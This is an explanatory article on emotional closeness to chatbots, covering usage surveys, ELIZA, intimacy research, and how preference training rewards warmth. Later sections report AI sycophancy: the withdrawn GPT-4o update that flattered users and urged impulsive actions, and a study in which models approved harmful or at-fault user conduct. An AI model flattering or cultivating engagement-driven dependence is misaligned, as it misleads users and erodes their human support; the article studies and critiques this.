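# Conversational AI that feels intimate: emotional dependence, hidden incentives and the loss of human support

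## What the concern is and whom it affects

Conversational AI is software that replies in ordinary language and can converse on almost any subject. People use it mainly to look things up or get work done, but a sizeable minority also confide in it, and some come to feel close to it. That feeling comes from how the system converses, which can seem attentive or caring whether or not the system has any feelings. Researchers can study how this impression affects people without settling that question. The concern is what happens when companies can sell a product that produces closeness cheaply, at any hour, to anyone with a phone.

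Emotional conversations with a chatbot often start with a routine task. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a firm but civil email to a colleague. To explain the tone she wants, she mentions that they quarrelled in front of the whole team on Tuesday and that she has slept badly since. The chatbot writes a decent email, but it also says that being contradicted in public hurts and that her reaction makes sense, then asks how she is doing now. She had not asked for comfort, but she answers the question.

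Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, give the tense email as a typical starting point for dependence. They compare it to a friendship at work, where one colleague lets something personal slip, the other is kind about it, and the relationship changes. Their evidence includes an analysis of a Reddit forum on AI companions, which suggests that many members had not been looking for a companion. Forum members do not represent the general public, but this route is plausible, since at eleven at night the woman's friends are asleep and the chatbot is already open. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, read Reddit discussions to find out why people take their troubles to a chatbot. Users valued its constant availability, its anonymity, and the sense that they were not being judged or burdening anyone.

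This exchange raises four worries. One is felt intimacy. The woman may feel understood because of a reply that would have been much the same for anyone who typed what she did. Another is emotional dependence, which would take longer to develop. She might come back night after night and eventually feel she needs the conversations, even though they no longer do her much good.

The company's concealed incentives are a separate problem. A user cannot tell whether the company has the chatbot ask how she is doing because it helps people or because it keeps them typing. If the chatbot later recommends a meditation app, she cannot tell whether somebody paid for the recommendation. The chatbot can also divert her from human support. Without it, she might have told a friend about a quarrel on the way home, and the friend might have noticed that this was her third bad week in a row.

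Emotional dependence, hidden incentives and the loss of human support can each occur without the others. A sponsor can influence a user who feels nothing for the chatbot, and a user can feel very close to a chatbot and still keep in touch with her friends.

### How a chat product is built

Every such product runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. It produces a reply by repeating this step. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing. A good deal of that writing consists of people consoling, flattering and confiding in one another, so the model can produce comforting words before anyone designs a companion.

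After that stage, a model is still poor at conversation and may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore put it through preference training, in which people compare possible answers and the developer adjusts the model to give the kinds they rate more highly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically train for approval in brief, isolated interactions, while users talk with the product for months. The answer people like most in one conversation may not be the one they would choose after many.

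The provider's instructions come next. The company places this text before the user's first message, and the user ordinarily never sees it. The instructions can call for short answers, rule out certain subjects or give the model a name and a flirtatious personality. The same model can come across as a clerk or a girlfriend, depending on its instructions.

Many products also have memory. The software around the model, not the model itself, saves notes or past messages and feeds the relevant ones back in with the user's next message. If a user describes a quarrel with a colleague on Tuesday, the chatbot can ask on Friday how things went.

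Companies fund these products through subscriptions, advertising or fees from other businesses. Shi and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to design for engagement, meaning measured use such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. A company can see changes in engagement within days, but those figures don't show whether the woman still confides in her friends. A company can drift towards products that hold people's attention even if nobody on its staff wants users to become dependent.

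The comforting sentences in the reply she received could therefore have come from several sources, and she can't tell which. The model may be echoing ordinary human writing, raters may have liked comforting replies, the model may have been instructed to be warm, or a product team may have found that warm replies bring people back.

### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

A companion app is a chatbot sold mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot built for many tasks, though people also use it for emotional support. The two kinds of product can use very similar language models. They differ mostly in their instructions, their persona and what customers think they are getting.

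Early research and public attention went largely to companion apps, and they suggested a fairly narrow group of users who were lonely, isolated or deliberately looking for a substitute for human company. Most of the emotional use turns out to happen elsewhere. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed UK adults about companionship, social interaction and emotional support from AI, 5% had used a system designed for companionship, while 68% used general-purpose AI for these purposes. (The 68% cannot be a share of all adults, since only a third had used AI this way at all. It presumably describes that third.)

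US figures show a similar pattern. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 64% had used Gemini, compared with 8% who had used Character.AI.

The two product types also overlap in use. In the Elon survey, 19% had given their chatbot a name and 16% had customised its personality. Someone who does this with a general-purpose assistant makes it somewhat more like a companion app, and a rule that applies only to products marketed as companions might not cover this use.

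### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates run from 4% to 72%, depending on whom the surveyors asked and what they counted.

The UK figures come from a questionnaire that 2,026 adults filled in before a four-week trial of repeated chatbot use. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample matched the census on basic demographics, though people who sign up for a month of talking with an AI may be more likely than others to have tried it already.

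Pew Research Center got much lower numbers in the United States. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reports that 10% ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% use them for companionship. Part of the gap arises because these are percentages of all adults, and about half of US adults do not use chatbots at all, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report from the same survey in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Among those who do, roughly one in five gets emotional support or advice from them, not far from the 25% of users that Shi and colleagues cite from another national survey. The UK question also included "social interaction", which can cover a good deal of idle chat.

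The Elon survey, from May 2026, put the share at 27% of adult internet users. That figure is generous because it includes anyone who had used a chatbot "to amuse or entertain themselves". Amusement was the most common of the listed purposes, at 66% of the group, while 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely. Still, the survey gives a rough idea of how often users notice the things that worry researchers. Thirty-six per cent felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, and 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. Just over a quarter said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. Only 6% said that it at times discourages them from talking with others, although a chatbot can take the place of a friend without doing so.

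Counting conversations instead of people gives an even smaller figure. Reports from the providers of ChatGPT and Claude, summarised by Shi and colleagues, put emotional support at about 3% of interactions. This is broadly consistent with the surveys, since a person who opens a chatbot forty times in a month and looks for comfort once counts as a user for emotional support, but contributes only one such conversation in forty, or 2.5%. The figure also depends on how analysts classify mixed cases such as the email exchange, which is mostly a writing task. With billions of exchanges a day, 3% is still a very large number of conversations.

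Age is one of the factors that matter most. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 20% of adults aged 18 to 29 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over. In the UK sample, younger people were also more likely to have used AI for company or support, and heavy users of AI were far more likely to have done so than people who rarely or never used it. The link with heavy use could arise because ordinary use leads people to seek support, or because some people simply take everything to a chatbot.

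Estimates for teenagers vary widely. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, also from 2025, found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. According to Futurism, the Common Sense survey defined companions as tools that take on a persona, as opposed to general-use chatbots like ChatGPT. But only 64% of teenagers told Pew that they use any chatbot, so some Common Sense respondents probably had a general-purpose assistant in mind despite the definition. The 72% also counts anyone who tried a companion even once. Pew's 12% is the safer figure for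 emotional support.

*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports Common Sense Media data showing that nearly half of 9-to-12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. According to the article, most children turn to chatbots for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. It combines these uses, so it gives no separate figure for emotional use.

The widest survey outside the United States comes from the pollster Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a companion were lonelier on average, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had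 affected their social lives, or something else had caused both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so only a small share of those who used AI as a companion could have lacked one.

Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots for support, but they do not seem to view this use more favorably than US adults overall. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% think the reverse. Among adults under 30, the figures were 49% and 23%. The survey asked for opinions about other people's use, so it cannot show the effects of that use.

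### Attachment, reliance and emotional dependence

Writers on this subject often use three words interchangeably. Imagining a week-long outage of a chatbot service helps distinguish them.

When a chatbot goes offline for several days, its users can react in different ways. A retired man who talks to it every evening about his garden is sad. He mentions it to his daughter, and on the third evening he rings an old friend instead. He has an attachment, a felt bond that shows itself when the other party is gone. A manager who has used the chatbot for a year to check every awkward message finds that her emails now take twice as long, but she misses it only as a useful tool. She has developed reliance, which means she brings it problems and acts on its answers. A student tries to open the app forty times on the first day, even though the conversations stopped cheering him up weeks ago and he had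 been skipping dinners with his flatmates to have them. He has developed emotional dependence, a felt need for the system that persists even when it brings little benefit or crowds out other parts of life.

Researchers do not always distinguish attachment from reliance in the same way. Kirk and colleagues' core measure of attachment is how sad people feel when their conversations with the AI end. They also treat reliance as a marker of attachment, and measure it by whether people want to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, act on its advice or use its information. Attachment and reliance surely go together in many people, but the manager's case shows why a high reliance score need not mean that someone is attached to the AI.

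To describe dependence, Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychology of motivation between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together. The warning sign is wanting the conversations more while liking them less, as the student does. This pattern appears in severe, rarer forms in gambling and substance abuse. People know the milder, more common form from their phones, where the habit takes time from sleep, exercise or friends.

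As Kirk and colleagues point out, attachment alone is not harm. In long human relationships, the early excitement fades while the bond deepens, and we don't consider this a disorder because the relationship still benefits the people in it. The retired man may well be better off with his evening chats than without them. In the Elon survey, 24% of people said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", but this measures attachment, not how many of them are being harmed. The same is true of OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. To identify people like the student, researchers would have to ask whether the conversations still help and what people have given up for them, and then ask again a month later.

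## How conversational style creates a feeling of closeness

People felt that a computer was listening to them long before language models existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that conversed by rearranging the user's own words. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's rules in *ELIZA* in enough detail that a patient reader could apply them by hand. He hoped the explanation would stop people from feeling that the program was listening.

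### One ELIZA exchange, step by step

Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me." The program looks up each word from left to right in a small dictionary of keywords and finds "you". That keyword has a list of patterns, which the program tries in turn until one fits. One pattern fits any sentence in which "me" comes somewhere after "you", and it splits this sentence into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program drops the first piece, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and puts a stock phrase at the front. It prints "What makes you think I hate you".

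A therapist might well say the same thing, but the program has only copied the word "hate" from the user's sentence into its reply. If the user had typed "It seems that you blorf me", it would have answered "What makes you think I blorf you".

Weizenbaum added refinements that make the copying harder to notice. Each pattern has several answers, and the program uses them all before repeating one. The keyword "everybody" outranks "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so "I know everybody laughed at me" can produce "Who in particular are you thinking of". When a sentence contains no keyword, the program falls back on "Please go on" or "I see". It can also save a remark containing "my" and return to it when it has nothing else to work with. A user who mentioned early on that her boyfriend made her come here might read, several lines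 later, "Earlier you said your boyfriend made you come here", as though someone had been thinking about the remark.

The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can respond as if he knew nothing about the world. If a patient says he went for a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum noted that the patient makes this assumption himself, and that it helps him keep "his sense of being heard and understood". The patient then credits his conversation partner with background knowledge and insight.

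Some people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had asked him to leave the room while she talked with it. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That seems too strong for the secretary, at least, since people can want privacy without holding a false belief about the program, just as they do when writing a diary. The term "ELIZA effect" has since come to describe the habit of reading understanding or feeling into a program's output because of its wording, whether or not the person thinks the program is human.

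### From social habit to intimacy

In their influential book *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply the rules of social life to computers out of habit, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In one of their experiments, people worked with a computer and then rated it. They gave kinder ratings when they answered the questions on that same computer than when they used a different one, much as people soften a criticism when they deliver it face to face. Nass and Youngme Moon later called such behaviour "mindless", meaning that a few cues, such as speech or turn-taking, are enough to trigger the habit, whatever the person believes about machines.

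In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people are more likely to attribute a humanlike mind to something when what they know about humans seems to apply to it, when they need to predict its behaviour, and when they want company. All three conditions hold for the woman with the tense email, because the chatbot replies in fluent English, she has no better theory of how it works, and her friends are asleep. The same group later linked anthropomorphism to loneliness in particular.

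Neither theory explains closeness, since people are polite to bank clerks and credit them with minds without feeling close to them. To explain it, researchers mostly rely on a model of intimacy that the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver published in 1988. In their model, one person discloses something personal and the other responds. If the first person finds the response understanding, validating and caring, she feels closer and is likely to disclose more. Validation here means treating her feelings as legitimate, beyond getting the facts right.

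The discloser's interpretation of the response, which psychologists call perceived responsiveness, is central to the model. Between people, that interpretation is usually a fair guide to what the listener feels, since most of us find it tiring to fake interest for long. But the model depends only on the interpretation, so a reply that the discloser takes as caring moves them to the next step, wherever the reply came from.

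### The cues in current systems

An anthropomorphic cue is a feature of wording, voice or behaviour that encourages people to treat a system as a person. Today's chatbots have many more than ELIZA did, and most of these cues relate to a particular step of the Reis and Shaver model.

Mirroring is the oldest of the techniques that make a conversation feel close. When a woman writes that a colleague contradicted her in front of the team, a reply that begins by restating this shows that her message was received. Naming an emotion has a stronger effect. If she described only the events and the reply calls them humiliating, she can compare the word with what she felt, and an accurate guess makes her feel better understood than a restatement would. The reply can then validate her feelings with "Your reaction makes sense" and add a follow-up question, which invites her to disclose more and starts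 the cycle again. Huang and colleagues identified this kind of validation and reflective prompting as two of the mechanisms that produce emotional support in the conversations people describe on Reddit.

When an AI claims to have feelings or experiences, confiding seems mutual, as it is in human intimacy. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) draws on interviews with people who had AI partners. When the partner shared more about itself, interviewees felt invited to share more in return. One woman sent a photograph of herself in a new dress after her AI partner assured her that it would not store the picture. The company decides what its servers keep and isn't bound by what the character says, even though the assurance sounds like a lover's promise.

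Some users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) felt understood because their companion's invented life experiences resembled their own. Another participant traced the start of her romance to an essay her companion wrote on a topic they were discussing, which ended by thanking "my human partner". She asked what that meant, the companion asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. These interviews show how such a relationship can begin, but not how often it happens.

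A chatbot that remembers past conversations can make users feel cared for. When a friend asks how a quarrel turned out, the question is evidence that he has thought about it since, but the same question from a chatbot shows only that the software retrieved a note. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes the bond between user and AI as grounded in this kind of familiarity, built from the user's routine, personal details and past conversations. A spoken voice adds tone and timing, and the work of Reeves and Nass suggests that people will respond socially to cues such as speech.

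Speed and tirelessness are odder cases because they are not humanlike. People take time to type, so when a German team wanted volunteers to believe that they were chatting with a live partner, it inserted random waits of three to ten seconds. Yet an instant reply also spares the user the uneasy minutes of wondering whether she has said too much. And a chatbot's tenth answer can be as warm as its first, whereas a friend who hears the same story for the fourth time will start to look tired, which tells the speaker that it may be time to stop.

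The number of these cues a model shows without special instructions varies with the set-up. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, compared a chatbot in its default setting with a version instructed to be warm and a version instructed to be factual. Users rated the default version much like the factual one, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, got a very different result when they used a one-sentence prompt to have Google's PaLM 2 model invent six students and answer personal questions as each of them. A word-counting program scored the answers for self-disclosure, meaning references to oneself, to emotions and to other people. The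 invented students averaged 38.0 and six real students 32.3, although the prompt didn't ask the model to be open or emotional. Both findings can hold, because a model answering as an assistant may keep to the task, while one playing a character can draw on the many characters in literature who confide in others.

### Experiments on warmth and disclosure

If style produces closeness, changing a chatbot's style while keeping the same model should change how close people feel. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, tested this with 115 people, mostly students, and a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, varying the two separately. Each of these participants talked to the chatbot in every combination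 and rated each one on seven-point scales after two exchanges.

Raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium increased ratings of its human-likeness by 1.0 point. Raising it from minimal to maximal increased them by 1.3 points, and the difference between medium and maximal was not statistically significant. A chatbot therefore does not have to be effusive to seem human. Warmth also made people feel closer to the chatbot. Competence had no detectable effect on human-likeness, but it affected trust much more than warmth did. Trust rose by 2.3 points between the lowest and highest levels of competence, and by only 0.6 between the lowest and highest levels of warmth.

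The remaining participants encountered a chatbot whose wording varied in two kinds of empathy. Wording that showed an understanding of the user's feelings raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.4 points and trust by about 0.5. Wording that suggested the chatbot shared those feelings raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.5 points but did not change trust.

Telari and colleagues studied intimacy more directly. In their first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted with a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. Those who got the warm version felt closer to the chatbot than those who got the factual or default version, and they thought it more capable of emotion. In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones. The personal questions led people to disclose more. People who disclosed more saw the chatbot as more responsive,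 and those who saw it as more responsive felt closer to it. This is the sequence Reis and Shaver described. However, the researchers controlled only the questions and the style. They measured disclosure and perceived responsiveness without controlling them, so the order of those steps is partly assumed from the theory. According to Dolan, the depth of the questions mattered only indirectly, by giving the chatbot more to be supportive about, and tone remained the stronger influence.

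Kleinert and colleagues compared how close people felt to AI and human partners. In their study, 492 German university students spent about fifteen minutes on a version of the Fast Friends procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The partner's answers came either from six real students or from six fictional students invented by PaLM 2. Participants then showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

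Among those who believed the partner was human and answered the deep questions, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with the real students' answers, a gap of roughly a third of a standard deviation. With small-talk questions, closeness was higher with the real students' answers, but the difference was not significant. People felt closer to partners who disclosed more (a correlation of 0.24), which fits the explanation that the AI's answers created more closeness because they were more open. A real student who describes a treasured memory to a stranger risks a cold reaction, but the AI took no such risk because its memories were invented.

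The set-up limits what we can conclude from this about human company. The real students had written their answers quickly and in advance, for someone they would not talk to, and the researchers used only six of them. No partner of either kind reacted to anything the participant wrote. Closeness still grew, just from trading confidences with prepared text that participants took to be a live partner.

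### What an AI label changes

An AI label is a notice that the user's conversation partner is an AI. Experimenters can attach it to a reply written by either a person or an AI, which lets them separate the effect of the words from the effect of what the user believes about who wrote them.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) studied people who had described an emotionally difficult situation. Each received a reply written by Microsoft's Bing Chat or by a person, with a label, sometimes false, saying whether it came from an AI or a person. According to the researchers' employer, the University of Southern California (USC, 2024), the AI's messages made people feel more heard, but believing that a message came from AI made them feel less heard. The two effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports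 that, in this study, people felt equally heard and understood by either source when the labels were accurate. However, the human writers had no training in emotional support. The AI's messages did better partly because they offered comfort and fewer practical suggestions, whereas people tend to be quick to give advice.

Later experiments confirmed that people find a reply less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote all the replies and only the stated author varied. Participants rated replies as more empathic when they thought a human had written them, but gave lower ratings if they guessed that AI had helped with a "human" reply. The pattern came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.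 That makes sense, because "I feel for you" depends on someone having the feeling, while "I can see why you're upset" may be just as useful from any source.

Where researchers have measured the penalty for being labelled as AI, it is modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice, and those who thought a human had written it found it more empathic by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27). Advice credited to a human working with AI did no better than advice credited to AI alone. Kleinert and colleagues found a similar gap in closeness, which averaged 4.17 among people who believed their partner was human and 3.72 among those who believed it was an AI. The second group also wrote shorter answers, about 182 words against 198. But closeness still rose by about one point over the session among people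 who knew they were reading an AI's answers. Their paper's title says that AI does better than humans only when it is labelled as human. The evidence for "only" is thin, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

Believing that a partner is a chatbot does not always make people feel worse after a conversation. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, by Folk, Yu and Dunn, 801 people shared good news with a partner whose replies were either more or less supportive. How they felt afterwards depended on the partner's style, not on whether they believed it was a chatbot or a human.

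Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, come closest to testing a label as a product would show it. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a permanent banner saying that the chatbot was AI, not human. This banner had no detectable effect on how understood, validated or cared for people felt, or on any other rating. Even a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them when they were wrong did not reduce how understood and cared for they felt.

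The earlier experiments by Yin's and Kleinert's teams, which seem to conflict with this result, compared people who believed their partner was an AI with people who believed it was human. Ibrahim's participants presumably knew they were using a chatbot whether or not they saw a banner, so the banner told them nothing new. Users of ChatGPT or Replika are in much the same position, so a label may not protect them.

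Knowing that the partner is an AI can make a reply seem less heartfelt, but it can also help people feel better and make it easier for them to confess something embarrassing. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 employed US adults, on support after minor unpleasant events such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the supporter was an AI, and they felt better as a result. They also expected little empathy from an AI, so an ordinary kind reply exceeded their expectations. The studies relied on self-reports taken immediately afterwards, and expectations may rise as people get used to kind replies.

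In all of these studies, the researchers assigned the partners. When given a choice, Rubin's participants consistently picked a human for emotional engagement, and *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same preference. People who confide in chatbots in daily life have either overcome that preference or have no person available at the time, so the average penalty found in an experiment may overstate how much the label bothers them.

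### Seeming to care and caring

A reply can seem caring to the person who gets it whether or not the sender cares about them. A friend who cares wants things to go well for the woman for her own sake, keeps wanting that after they hang up, and will go to some trouble to help, perhaps by driving over. He might also tell her that she started the quarrel, which could be more caring even if it seemed less so that evening.

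Writers disagree about whether intimacy must be mutual. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) summarises the view of the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who calls what chatbots offer "artificial intimacy" and holds that language models cannot return what users give because they lack consciousness. *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, by contrast, accepts that intimacy need not be reciprocated in the usual sense, or even involve a human partner. The disagreement is partly about what "intimacy" means. Both sides can agree that the user's feeling of closeness is real but does not show that the chatbot returns it.

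Feeling close to a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot has feelings. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and a chatbot's training would lead it to produce warm replies whether or not it had feelings. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a certain chatbot has feelings. She thinks it would send a caring reply 95% of the time if it had them and 90% of the time if it did not. After reading such a reply, she should raise her estimate to about 10.5%. These figures are made up, but any pair of nearly equal probabilities would change her estimate only slightly. Ten more replies of the same kind would add less evidence than they seem to, because they share a cause.

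Developers can train or instruct a model to deny having feelings, so "I'm just a program" is also weak evidence. If a company asked for the warm tone, that explains the wording but leaves open what else is going on in the system. We can be confident that ELIZA understood nobody because we can read its rules and see that nothing in them depends on what "hate" means. We could not have learned this from the transcripts alone. Language models are far more complicated, and people disagree about what their workings amount to and what consciousness requires, even after thinking hard about both questions.

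People's impressions of whether AI is conscious are also unreliable because conversational style can change them. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking AI made AI seem more conscious to people. The worries about chatbots don't depend on whether they are conscious, though. A user who stops calling her friends loses contact with them even if the chatbot meant what it said.

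## Why training rewards warmth and flattery, and what flattery does to judgement

People feel closer to a chatbot that is warm and takes their side, and they tend to rate its answers more highly. Developers use such ratings to train chatbots, so raters' mild preference for validation can become a strong tendency in the chatbot to validate users.

### How a preference becomes a habit

Suppose the woman with the tense email describes the quarrel, and the model drafts two replies. One says that her reaction makes sense and that her colleague had no business contradicting her in public. The other says that the quarrel sounds painful and asks whether he might have had a point. In preference training, human raters choose between replies like these. Developers use many thousands of their choices to train a second program, called a preference model, to score any answer. The chatbot then learns to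 produce answers that score highly. Developers need the preference model because raters could never read every answer the chatbot produces in training.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common approach. It adds that developers now often train on text generated from written principles as well, but that human feedback is still central.

The usual formula for the raters' choices is

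P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score of an answer and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer A's chance of winning gets to 1.

Suppose raters choose the validating reply 60% of the time. Under the formula, its score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A chatbot trained on the score alone would end up giving the validating reply every time, and it might also drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of weight β, the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of the validating reply by 1.5^(1/β). If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 58. A chatbot that began at even odds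 then ends up giving the validating reply about 98% of the time, even though raters chose the other reply 40% of the time.

At the same weight, even a 52% preference would take the chatbot from 50% to about 69%. The chatbot would match the raters' own 60% only if the weight were 1.

This simplified example assumes one question with two possible answers, a preference model that has learned the raters' choices perfectly, and training that runs to its mathematical limit. In practice, developers combine scores from several sources, some of which may penalise flattery. The example shows how training can amplify a slight majority preference, but not how often any actual product flatters people.

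Sensible raters can prefer the validating reply because they have heard only the user's side, and nothing happens to them if she falls out with her colleague for good. They also judge the reply immediately, whereas in the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of a relationship-seeking AI faded over a month.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It had released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

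The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Stored memories of the user made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI published this early assessment a week after the release. It included no test that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

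OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery and had no release test that measured it. The company followed the users' reaction and released the update. A trial based on whether people like a model was unlikely to catch this problem, because it has the same weakness as a reward signal based on whether they like an answer.

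OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement about the rollback, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to consider blocking a release over personality problems.

Some flattery may be deliberate. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin has said that developers deliberately trained models to flatter after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. This is one person's account, but the motive is easy to believe, especially in a company that earns advertising revenue from the time people spend with its product.

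### How often models take the user's side

Users noticed the GPT-4o update within days because its flattery was so blatant. Milder flattery is harder to spot. Earlier research mostly studied the narrower question of whether a model would agree with a factual mistake, such as "Nice is the capital of France". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can flatter a user in this way even while disagreeing with her, as when she writes "I think I did something wrong" and it answers that she did what was right for her.

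The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen on three sets of text. Among replies that took a clear position, they counted how often each model approved of what the user had done or planned to do. GPT-4o classified the longer replies, and the researchers checked its labels against those of human readers.

One set held 3,027 requests for personal advice, with replies from newspaper columnists or popular replies from Reddit. Another held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers kept only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault 51% of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins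 are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

The last set contained 6,560 statements mentioning potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto documents for a university. The models approved 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

The study's best-known number is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Most readers would take this as a relative difference, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* told them that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm their point of view. The underlying figures show a gap in percentage points. The counts for the advice requests, which appear in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), work out to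 an average approval rate of 87% for the models and 39% for humans. That is a gap of 48 points, and it means that the models approved more than twice as often. (The *Science* paper gives 48% for these requests and 49% as its overall figure.)

These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests and 68% of the human ones. The researchers dropped them because human readers could not reliably tell a neutral reply from an implicitly approving one. When all replies are counted, humans explicitly approved about 12% of the time, and two of the models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, approved no more often than that. The models differed from humans more consistently in how rarely they criticised. Humans explicitly disapproved in 19% of their replies, and the models in only 2% to 7%.

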